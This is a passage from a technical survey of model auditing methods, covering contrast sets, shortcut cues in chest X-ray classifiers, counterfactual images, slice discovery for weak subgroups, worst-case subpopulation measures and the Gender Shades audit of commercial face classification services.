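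The 67 percent figure is a property of SNLI, so it still applies to anyone who uses the dataset. The gap between easy and hard cases was measured on models from 2018, and an auditor would have to measure it again for a current language model.

### Contrast sets

The alterations so far remove information, but in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test cases slightly so that the correct answer changed. In one case, photographs are paired with a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other, and changing "two" to "three" makes the sentence false. The cases that an expert makes from one original form a contrast set. Contrast sets reveal models that keep the same answer when it should change, which searches with label-preserving perturbations can't do.

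The experts edited cases from ten datasets without consulting a model, so that the new cases wouldn't target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues recommend editing existing cases over gathering more test cases in the original way, which would reproduce the original biases. They report accuracy and consistency, which is the share of sets for which the model gets the original and every edited version right.

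| Dataset and task | Original accuracy | Accuracy on edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

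Consistency is low partly because a model must get every case in a set right. An NLVR2 set contains the original and about two edited cases, so a model with these accuracy figures and independent errors would do this in roughly 27 percent of sets, which is close to the measured 30.1 percent. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a problem than the low consistency.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", since a model can pass one and still fail on edits that the set doesn't include. Their figures also come from 2020 models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are much weaker than current language models.

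### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

In medicine, a shortcut can come from the way hospitals collect images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2 percent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

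A model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because the model can gain from identifying which hospital an image came from. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test. At Indiana the model scored 0.815, no worse than models trained on a single hospital system, so combining the data had inflated the test score without making the model worse.

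To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues trained a new model on each of several datasets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital, with the overall rate kept at 5 percent.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
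| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, scores rose on images from the same hospitals, while scores at Indiana were lower than with balanced data. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain by about ±0.09, but in the most unbalanced cases the two columns differ by far more than that. An outside auditor couldn't repeat this experiment on a finished model, because it requires training new ones.

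Removing one cue from the images might not have changed the model's accuracy, even if the model was using the hospital as a shortcut. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied heavily on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence.

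Early COVID-19 classifiers could use an even stronger shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a common way of building the training data, taking every positive image from one collection and every negative image from another. Any difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. Their models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

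DeGrave and colleagues used the models' gradients to find which parts of an image mattered, then tested those parts by editing images, a step that needs only queries. They mainly suspected laterality markers, the letters or tokens that label the patient's left or right side. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

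A test at a new hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets, so a model that relied on positioning could still do well on the second dataset. Such a test would probably also miss a model's reliance on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a model for detecting collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

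An auditor can also check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, and neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. Models trained on that Spanish dataset also did badly on images from elsewhere, so a dataset that passes these two checks can still have other shortcuts.

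### Generated counterfactual X-rays

Swapping a marker by hand is easy, but nobody can cut and paste a different scanner or a different disease. Researchers now use image generators to produce counterfactual images, which show how the same patient's X-ray might have looked if one thing had been different. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Encode the X-ray as a set of hidden variables that capture what is particular to this patient.
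2. Change one recorded attribute, such as the scanner.
3. Generate a new image from the same hidden variables and the changed attribute.

The auditor then gives both images to the classifier and compares its answers.

*RadEdit* (2023) describes a test set of 2,774 synthetic X-rays without COVID-19 that carry the markers typical of the positive dataset, so a classifier that relies on those markers should produce false positives. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Its developers suspected that models trained on many diagnoses at once use one disease as a cue for another, since diseases often occur together.

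These tests assume that the generator changes nothing else that matters. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used counterfactual images to detect shortcut learning in a medical classifier and measured how well their generator meets this condition. When they changed the direction from which the X-ray was taken, a separate network recognised the new direction in 99.6 percent of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8 percent, but it matched the original record on whether there was fluid around the lungs in only 72.6 percent. Some of those mismatches may be the checking network's mistakes. But if the generator sometimes adds or removes fluid, a fluid detector's changed output may be correct.

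### Errors caused by the alteration itself

The main objection to all these experiments is that a model may do worse on altered data simply because they look unlike anything in the training set. In the background experiment, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell about 20 points, from 96.2 percent on the original photographs to 76.3 percent on random backgrounds. The model lost about 14 of those points even when the new background came from the object's own class, probably in large part because of rough edges and traces of the old background. An auditor who compared only the original photographs with random backgrounds would have overstated this model's reliance on the background's class more than threefold.

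Images with the object removed have a different flaw, because the hole reveals the object's size. A model that Xiao and colleagues trained only on cut-out objects still classified 23 percent of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing.

A control image should be edited in the same way but keep the cue under test. DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the laterality markers. On the positive image, no random patch had as large an effect as the marker, and on the negative image only four did. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes a control for object recognition in which each cut-out object appears on plain black, plain white and a noise pattern with a mix of coarse and fine detail similar to that of natural photographs. If a model fails on only one of these, that background probably caused the failure.

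Retraining can show whether the altered data still contain enough information for the task. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, and its accuracy varied by no more than 3.8 points across the five test sets that kept the object. The objects were therefore still recognisable, although the new model was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Adler and colleagues retrained their models on obscured versions of the made-up data and got influence scores similar to the original models'. Neither result shows how the original model reacts to unfamiliar inputs, because retraining produces a different model.

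For text, the natural control is to have people do the same task. Gardner and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets. Researchers answered at least 100 cases they hadn't written. The table gives the fall in score, in percentage points, from the original cases to the edited ones.

| Dataset | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 15.2 | 3.0 |
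| Quoref | 15.1 | 6.8 |

People found the edited film reviews barely harder than the originals, so difficulty can't explain the model's errors on them. On Quoref, a test of working out whom a passage refers to, people's scores fell nearly half as much as the model's, which suggests that some of the edited questions were harder or less clear.

The most direct check on results from altered data is to compare them with results from real data that differ in the same way. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, either Philips or IDC. They used a generator to make the test images look as if they came from the other manufacturer's scanners, then tested the classifiers on real images from those scanners. Performance fell on real Philips images and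 rose on real IDC images, and results on the generated images had predicted both changes. On Philips images, the predicted change in average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks patients with pneumonia above the others, was off by 0.017 on average. Predictions based on simple alterations, such as blurring or raising the contrast, were off by 0.041 to 0.045.

Across 18 classifiers, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple alteration. The 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds because nine classifiers were tested on Philips images and nine on IDC images. A test that predicted only the direction of each change would put most pairs of classifiers in the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.53. The measured rank correlation was 0.49, which gives little reason to think that the images can be used to identify which of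 several classifiers will handle a particular new scanner best. Rank agreement was higher, at 0.83, when Stammel and colleagues changed the scanner and the patient's recorded sex together.

On mammograms, the counterfactual images predicted the direction of the change in 96 percent of cases but underestimated its size, especially for one older scanner. Training the generator also requires images from the new scanner, though they don't need diagnostic labels. A hospital about to buy a scanner could borrow these images from another hospital to get an early warning of such a change.

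## Methods that find the groups a model serves worst

An auditor who alters a dataset has to choose what to alter, such as the background of a photograph or the information about race. Often nobody knows in advance which group a classifier handles badly. In that case, the auditor can run the classifier on a labelled test set and search the results for a group with an unusually high error rate. Each test case needs only one query, so black-box access is enough for most of these methods. The search is harder, because any test set contains an enormous number of possible groups, and some have high error rates by chance.

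### Groups that a fixed list misses

Fairness audits usually compare a few groups chosen in advance, such as men and women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows how a classifier can pass such comparisons and still treat people very unequally. In its example, there are equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and the classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

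| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can accept men and women at equal rates, and black and white applicants at equal rates, yet reject every black woman. Kearns and colleagues found similar disparities in models trained by standard methods on real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that common techniques for making models fair often equalise results for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

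Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ groups of people who share some chosen set of them, so 10 attributes give 1,024 groups and 18 give 262,144. Nor can an auditor demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because any imperfect classifier has a 100 percent error rate on the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a rule of some fixed, simple form can define, and they require for each such group g that

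(share of people in g) × (gap between g's rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ.

The rate can be the acceptance rate or the false positive rate. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up 20 percent of the population may differ from the average by up to 5 percentage points, and a group that makes up 5 percent may differ by up to 20. The condition is looser for small groups by design, because their rates are hard to estimate.

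Even simple groups can show high error rates by chance. If an auditor checks 1,000 groups of 50 people each, and the classifier's true error rate is 10 percent in all of them, about three of the groups will show an error rate of 24 percent or more by luck. An auditor who finds a suspicious group should test it on new cases, or keep sampling from it until the result is clear.

### Why the search is hard

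Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants. If a group with share α has an acceptance rate that differs from 50 percent by β, someone who knows only whether each applicant belongs to the group can guess the decision correctly with probability

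1/2 + 2αβ.

In the example above, black women make up a quarter of the applicants and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the formula gives 75 percent. This matches the result of guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else, which is right for three of the four groups. Conversely, if some rule predicts the decisions better than chance, then the people for whom it predicts acceptance have a different acceptance rate from everyone else, and the auditor has found a group.

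Computer scientists call this kind of prediction problem agnostic learning, which means finding a good rule of a given form without assuming that a perfect one exists. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find an unfairly treated group in every dataset that contains one, even when the groups are defined by rules as simple as "black and female and over 60".

In practice, though, people routinely train useful models on problems that are hard in the worst case, and an auditor can use the same tools. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search a dataset about crime in US communities for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 protected attributes. If such a search finds a group, anyone can check the gap by counting, but a badly treated group may still exist if the search finds none, just as a failed search for adversarial perturbations doesn't prove that an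 image has none.

### The worst-off share of the population

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid the search by dropping the requirement that a group have a simple definition. The auditor chooses a set of attributes Z, such as age, race and income, and a minimum share α. The measure is the highest average loss over all subpopulations that differ only in their mix of Z and make up at least a share α of the population. Write μ(z) for the average loss among people with attributes z. Then

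W_α = sup E_Q[μ(Z)],

where Q ranges over all those subpopulations.

This looks like a search over infinitely many groups, but sorting is enough. The worst subpopulation consists of the people with the highest values of μ(Z), taken in order until they make up a share α. So the measure is a tail average,

W_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(1 − t) dt,

where q(u) is the value of μ(Z) at rank u, counting from the lowest. Investors use the same quantity, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to describe the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes.

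Suppose the attributes divide a population into four groups.

| Group | Share of population | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| B | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| C | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| D | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |

The overall error rate is 5.7 percent. The worst 5 percent of the population is group D, with an error rate of 40 percent. The worst 20 percent is D and C together, with an error rate of (2.0 + 1.5)/0.20 = 17.5 percent.

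Instead of choosing α, the auditor can set the highest tolerable loss ℓ̄ and find the smallest share for which the model stays within it:

α* = inf {α : W_α ≤ ℓ̄}.

If an error rate of 20 percent is tolerable, α* is 15 percent. The worst 15 percent of the population contains all of D, which contributes 2 points of error, and two thirds of C, which contributes 1 point. The total is 3 points, and 3/0.15 is 20 percent. Every subpopulation of at least that size therefore has an error rate of 20 percent or less. A smaller α* is better because the guarantee then covers smaller groups. With a limit of 10 percent, α* rises to 45 percent, so the same model could fail the standard for nearly half the population.

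The worst 15 percent in this example includes only some of the people in C, so it is not a group that anyone would name. With this measure, an auditor can learn how badly the model could serve a subpopulation of a given size, but may not get a description that helps developers fix the problem.

The result also depends heavily on Z. If the attributes only separated A and B from C and D, the worst 5 percent would have an error rate of 17.5 percent, which would hide the problem in group D. If the attributes identified each case, the worst 5 percent would consist entirely of errors, as it would for any classifier with an overall error rate above 5 percent. Two audits with the same α are comparable only if they also use the same Z.

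### Estimating the worst share

Real attributes rarely form four neat groups. With exact age, income and medical history, a test set may contain only one person with each combination, so the auditor sees whether the classifier was right about that person but not how often it is right about such people. Li and colleagues estimate the missing averages in two stages:

1. Divide the test set into several parts and set one aside.
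2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the classifier's loss from Z.
3. In the part set aside, take the share α of people with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions.
4. Add the average difference between actual and predicted losses for people in that share.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

Steps 3 and 4 together give approximately the actual average loss of the people the second model ranked worst. Those people weren't used to train the second model, so the method doesn't treat chance results as a pattern. But if the second model ranks people poorly, it will miss some of the worst-off, and the estimate will tend to be too low. Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary confidence interval is valid for large samples as long as the second model becomes accurate fast enough as the data grow.

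Li and colleagues tested the method on four networks that classify satellite images into 62 types of land use. Three were pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth was built on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They estimated each network's worst-case loss over subpopulations defined by region, date, other recorded details and, in one version, type of land use. The audit used images from before 2014, and the later test used images from 2016 to 2018.

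| Network | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa | Loss, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

All four networks had almost the same accuracy on the earlier images, between 59 and 61 percent. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. The worst-case measure favoured the CLIP network, increasingly so for smaller α, and that network did best on the later images. This is encouraging but not a strong test, since it involves only four networks, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP network because earlier work had already shown that such models cope well with new conditions. Even the CLIP network classified only 38 percent of images from Africa correctly.

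### Discovering groups without recorded attributes

Photographs and sentences often come without labels for useful attributes. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a chest drain, for example, dividing the data by age, sex or hospital won't isolate the patients without one. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that early tools for finding weak slices (groups of cases that share a describable property) could use only categories already recorded in the data. Slice discovery methods try to find such groups from the content of the inputs.

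Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a widely used method with three steps.

An **embedding** is a list of numbers that a network such as CLIP computes from an image. CLIP also computes embeddings of the same kind for phrases, and the embedding of a snow image is close to that of the phrase "snow".

**Clustering.** Domino fits a statistical model in which each example i belongs to one of several slices. For slice j, the fit depends on

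P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's answer. The examples in a slice therefore tend to have similar content and the same type of error, such as false alarms. A larger γ gives more weight to the errors, while γ = 0 would group images by content alone.

To describe a slice in words, Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference from thousands of candidates.

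In one example, most training photographs of birds also show sky, so the classifier wrongly detects birds in photographs of empty sky. Domino should group these false positives together and describe them with a word like "sky".

Both content and errors matter in the second step. *AIA²* (2026), which describes a later method, explains that clustering by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering by predictions alone groups unrelated inputs. The worst cluster of X-rays in the study by Bissoto and colleagues had a similar problem.

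Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the weak slices by making a subclass rare in the training data, making the label correlate with something else, or adding wrong labels. For some of the problems they simulated a classifier's answers instead of training one, because a trained classifier may have other weaknesses that a method would get no credit for finding.

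Domino found 36 percent of the slices, and earlier methods found at most 23 percent. For the photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of slice. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used white-box access to replace CLIP's embeddings with the trained classifier's own activations, the results for photographs were nearly 15 percentage points worse on average.

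Domino still missed almost two thirds of the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give people a false sense of security, and that CLIP's biases could make some groups harder to find.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Most work on slice discovery has judged a slice by whether its images have something in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked whether the slices lead people to true beliefs about the model. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without inducing any errors. They then looked at photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and counted an error when the network failed to detect the object.

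For each of five objects, the researchers produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot, and four by picking errors at random, for a total of 60. PlaneSpot clusters images using the audited network's activations and confidence, so it requires more than black-box access.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three participants saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at 20 images with the errors marked and wrote a hypothesis describing a group on which the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They then marked the images that fitted the description and rated how hard the slice was to describe. In total, the participants wrote 180 hypotheses.

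To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank all the images of that object by similarity to the description, then reviewed the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched it. They called the hypothesis correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the object. For 136 of the 180 hypotheses, they found at least 15 matching images, which they considered enough to test the hypothesis.

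| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than showing people a few random errors. People who saw random errors were right about a third of the time, so PlaneSpot's 49 percent is modest for an algorithm designed for the task.

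The last column shows that coherence is a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is correct. Participants found the slices from PlaneSpot and Domino equally coherent, and much easier to describe than random errors, but their hypotheses about Domino's slices were correct far more often. Across the two methods, the number of images that fitted the description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). Hypotheses were correct 60 percent of the time when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, and 61 percent of the time overall.

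Participants also disagreed about how to describe the slices. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from PlaneSpot and Domino, and all three descriptions differed for 30 percent. An audit report that relies on one person's description of a slice could easily have named a different group if someone else had described it.

### How selecting errors makes a sound group look bad

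Johnson and colleagues suspect that coherent slices mislead people because the algorithms that find them search for errors. An algorithm that selects for slices with a high error rate tends to include the model's failures within a group and leave out its successes.

Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of giraffes with zebras, and the network detects the giraffe in 166 of them, or 83 percent. It also detects 83 percent of all giraffes, so zebras make no difference. The algorithm forms a slice from 15 of the 34 failures and 5 of the successes. Every image in the slice shows a giraffe with a zebra, and accuracy is 25 percent. Almost anyone would conclude from the slice that zebras confuse the network. To correct this mistake, they would need to see the photographs that the algorithm left out, rather than more images from the slice.

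An auditor should treat a slice as a hypothesis about where the model fails, and test it by measuring accuracy on a separate sample of all inputs that fit the slice's description, as Gao and colleagues did with AdaVision.

Collecting such a sample fairly is difficult because, as Johnson and colleagues noticed, CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first. The network detected broccoli in 88 percent of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked most typical, but in 58 percent of all the broccoli photographs. The researchers therefore compared one CLIP sample with another instead of with the whole class. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network's accuracy on images that matched the descriptions fell from 47 to 30 percent when the images were ranked a different way. The three methods kept the same order under every variation the researchers tried, but the exact percentages are less certain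 than the standard errors suggest. Since Domino also relies on CLIP, the check may have favoured the kinds of group that Domino finds.

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, suggest labelling the whole dataset. Their tool, SemSlicer, takes a criterion such as "Muslim", writes a yes-or-no question about it, and has a language model answer that question for every text. The auditor can then measure the classifier's error rate on the texts marked "yes". Searching for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss many relevant comments. But the language model may also mark texts that don't fit the criterion. SemSlicer marked one comment as related to Muslims even though it complains about Turkey's ruling party and doesn't mention religion. If a toxicity filter handles political complaints badly, including them will make the measured error rate for texts about Muslims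 too high.

### Recent slice discovery methods

Newer methods try to produce more coherent slices, to test each description before reporting it, or to connect it with the model's reasoning.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, make coherence part of the search. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximise

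Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ + λ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and the second sum runs over all pairs. The weights may add up to no more than a set share of the dataset, and the examples with the highest weights form the slice. The first term favours errors, and the second favours examples that are close together. The method uses only the loss, so it also works for tasks other than classification.

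The table gives results on a benchmark from the Domino project. Each figure is the share of the discovered slice's top ten examples that belong to the known weak slice.

| Method | Label correlated with something else | Rare subclass | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

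The improvement is clear, and PlaneSpot's low scores are consistent with its weaker results in the user study. But the benchmark's slices are already known to be weak, so it can't be used to measure how often a method makes a group the model handles well appear weak. The new method still favors high loss, so it can select a group's failures just as the older methods can.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order. A language model first proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and looks for more in descriptions of the images. A second model then scores every object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each condition. The program keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. The scores don't depend on whether the detector was right, so successes and failures enter the group by the same rule, which avoids the problem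 with the zebras.

The test is fairly loose. The standard version calculates the trend in many small windows of the data and keeps the steepest, which can be steep by chance if there are enough windows. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark they built themselves. Three researchers defined 42 weak slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' answers outside those slices with correct ones. On average, 73 percent of their method's top ten results were right, compared with 63 percent for the best alternative. Real detectors also make scattered errors that belong to no slice, so the task is probably harder in practice.

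Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that Domino's descriptions can misstate the cause of the errors, because they come from CLIP, which has no connection with the audited classifier. Domino might label a slice "snow" when the classifier is reacting to low contrast. Konforti and colleagues work with classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those predictions to choose a class. By changing one predicted concept at a time, they can measure how much each contributes to the errors. This requires a classifier of that kind and access to its concept predictions, so an outside auditor who can only query the classifier can't do it. Such an auditor could instead alter the contrast of some images and see whether the answers change.

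### Groups too small to measure

A search through combinations of attributes often finds a group with very few test cases. If a classifier gets 16 of 20 people right, its measured accuracy is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 98 percent. Collecting more cases is the best remedy, but it may take years for a rare combination of age, ethnicity and illness.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, generate artificial cases instead. Their method, 3S, is for data in tables. It trains a generative model on the whole test set, uses it to produce many new records with labels for the small group, and runs the classifier on them. The method needs neither the classifier's training data nor its internals.

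The generator can help with small groups, even though it learns only from the original test set, because it learns from everyone in that set. If income rises with education in much the same way in every group, the generator can learn that relationship from thousands of people and apply it to a group with 20. The result can then be less noisy than a count of 20 cases.

van Breugel and colleagues tested this on five medical and financial datasets. They hid most of the real data, estimated accuracy for small groups from a small test set, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the hidden data. For groups defined by two attributes, such as young women, the estimates from real test cases were off by 20.29 points on average, and those from 3S by 11.90. That is a large improvement, but an average error of 12 points is still too big for an auditor who wants to know whether a group's accuracy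 is 10 points below everyone else's.

Generating more records doesn't remove the remaining error. With 10,000 artificial records, the usual formula gives a very narrow confidence interval, but it doesn't account for mistakes in the generator. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train several generators from different random starting points and base the interval on the spread of their estimates. With five or ten generators, these intervals were narrower than those from resampling the real cases and contained the true accuracy more often.

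The spread reveals only errors that differ between generators. Suppose a symptom predicts an illness in most patients but not in one small ethnic group, and the classifier relies on that symptom. With only 20 patients from the group to learn from, every generator may reproduce the majority's pattern, so the symptom will predict the illness in the group's artificial patients too. The performance estimate will then be high and the interval narrow, although the classifier fails on the group's real patients. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a group has very few cases.

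## Audits of systems in use

Comparing a classifier's error rates on small groups requires a test set with enough people in each group. Outside auditors of commercial products often have to build their own. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known audits of commercial products, did this for software that classifies people in photographs as male or female.

### A balanced set of faces

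Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the skin type of people in two existing test sets. In Adience, 86.2 percent had lighter skin. In IJB-A, a US government set meant to be geographically diverse, the figure was 79.6 percent, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people labelled each politician's sex from the name, title and photograph. A dermatologist decided the final skin type on a six-point medical scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru then reduced to "lighter" and "darker". They used skin type instead of race because people of one race can differ widely in colour, and racial categories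 vary between countries.

The finished set was 21.3 percent darker-skinned women, 25.0 percent darker-skinned men, 23.3 percent lighter-skinned women and 30.3 percent lighter-skinned men. The images are official portraits, in which the subjects face the camera in good light, so error rates on everyday photographs would probably be higher.

### Error rates by sex and skin type

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru submitted the portraits to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. All three returned a label, and IBM also returned a confidence score. The table gives the share of each group that each service labelled wrongly.

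| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Chance can't explain gaps as large as the one between IBM's error rates on darker women and lighter men. IBM's service made about one mistake on 385 lighter men. Its error rate on the roughly 271 darker women in the set has a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 40 percent.

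The paper defines its error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of "female" answers that were wrong. But the published numbers are consistent only if the error rate is the share of women whom the service classified as male, so the table uses that definition.

The overall error rate depends on who is in the test set. If the set had contained the four groups in IJB-A's proportions, the same IBM software would have had an overall error rate of about 5 percent instead of 12.

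### What could explain the gap

Nearly all the darker faces came from African parliaments and nearly all the lighter ones from European parliaments, whose photographs tended to be sharper and more uniform. The services' errors might therefore have been due to the photographs rather than skin color. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the politicians included 346 people with darker skin and 91 with lighter.

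The pattern held among the South African subjects, where Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and made no other errors. Face++ misclassified 36.0 percent of the darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1 percent. The comparison group of lighter-skinned women had only about 27 people, though, and a service that makes no errors on 27 people could still have a true error rate of around 10 percent.

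This check makes photo quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but it doesn't establish that skin colour caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data. This is an inference, because none of the companies had described its training data. An auditor could test part of it with the paired method, by changing only the skin tone in a photograph and resubmitting it.

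### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and Kairos. By then all three of the original companies had released new versions. The table shows the gap in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups each service handled worst and best.

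| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
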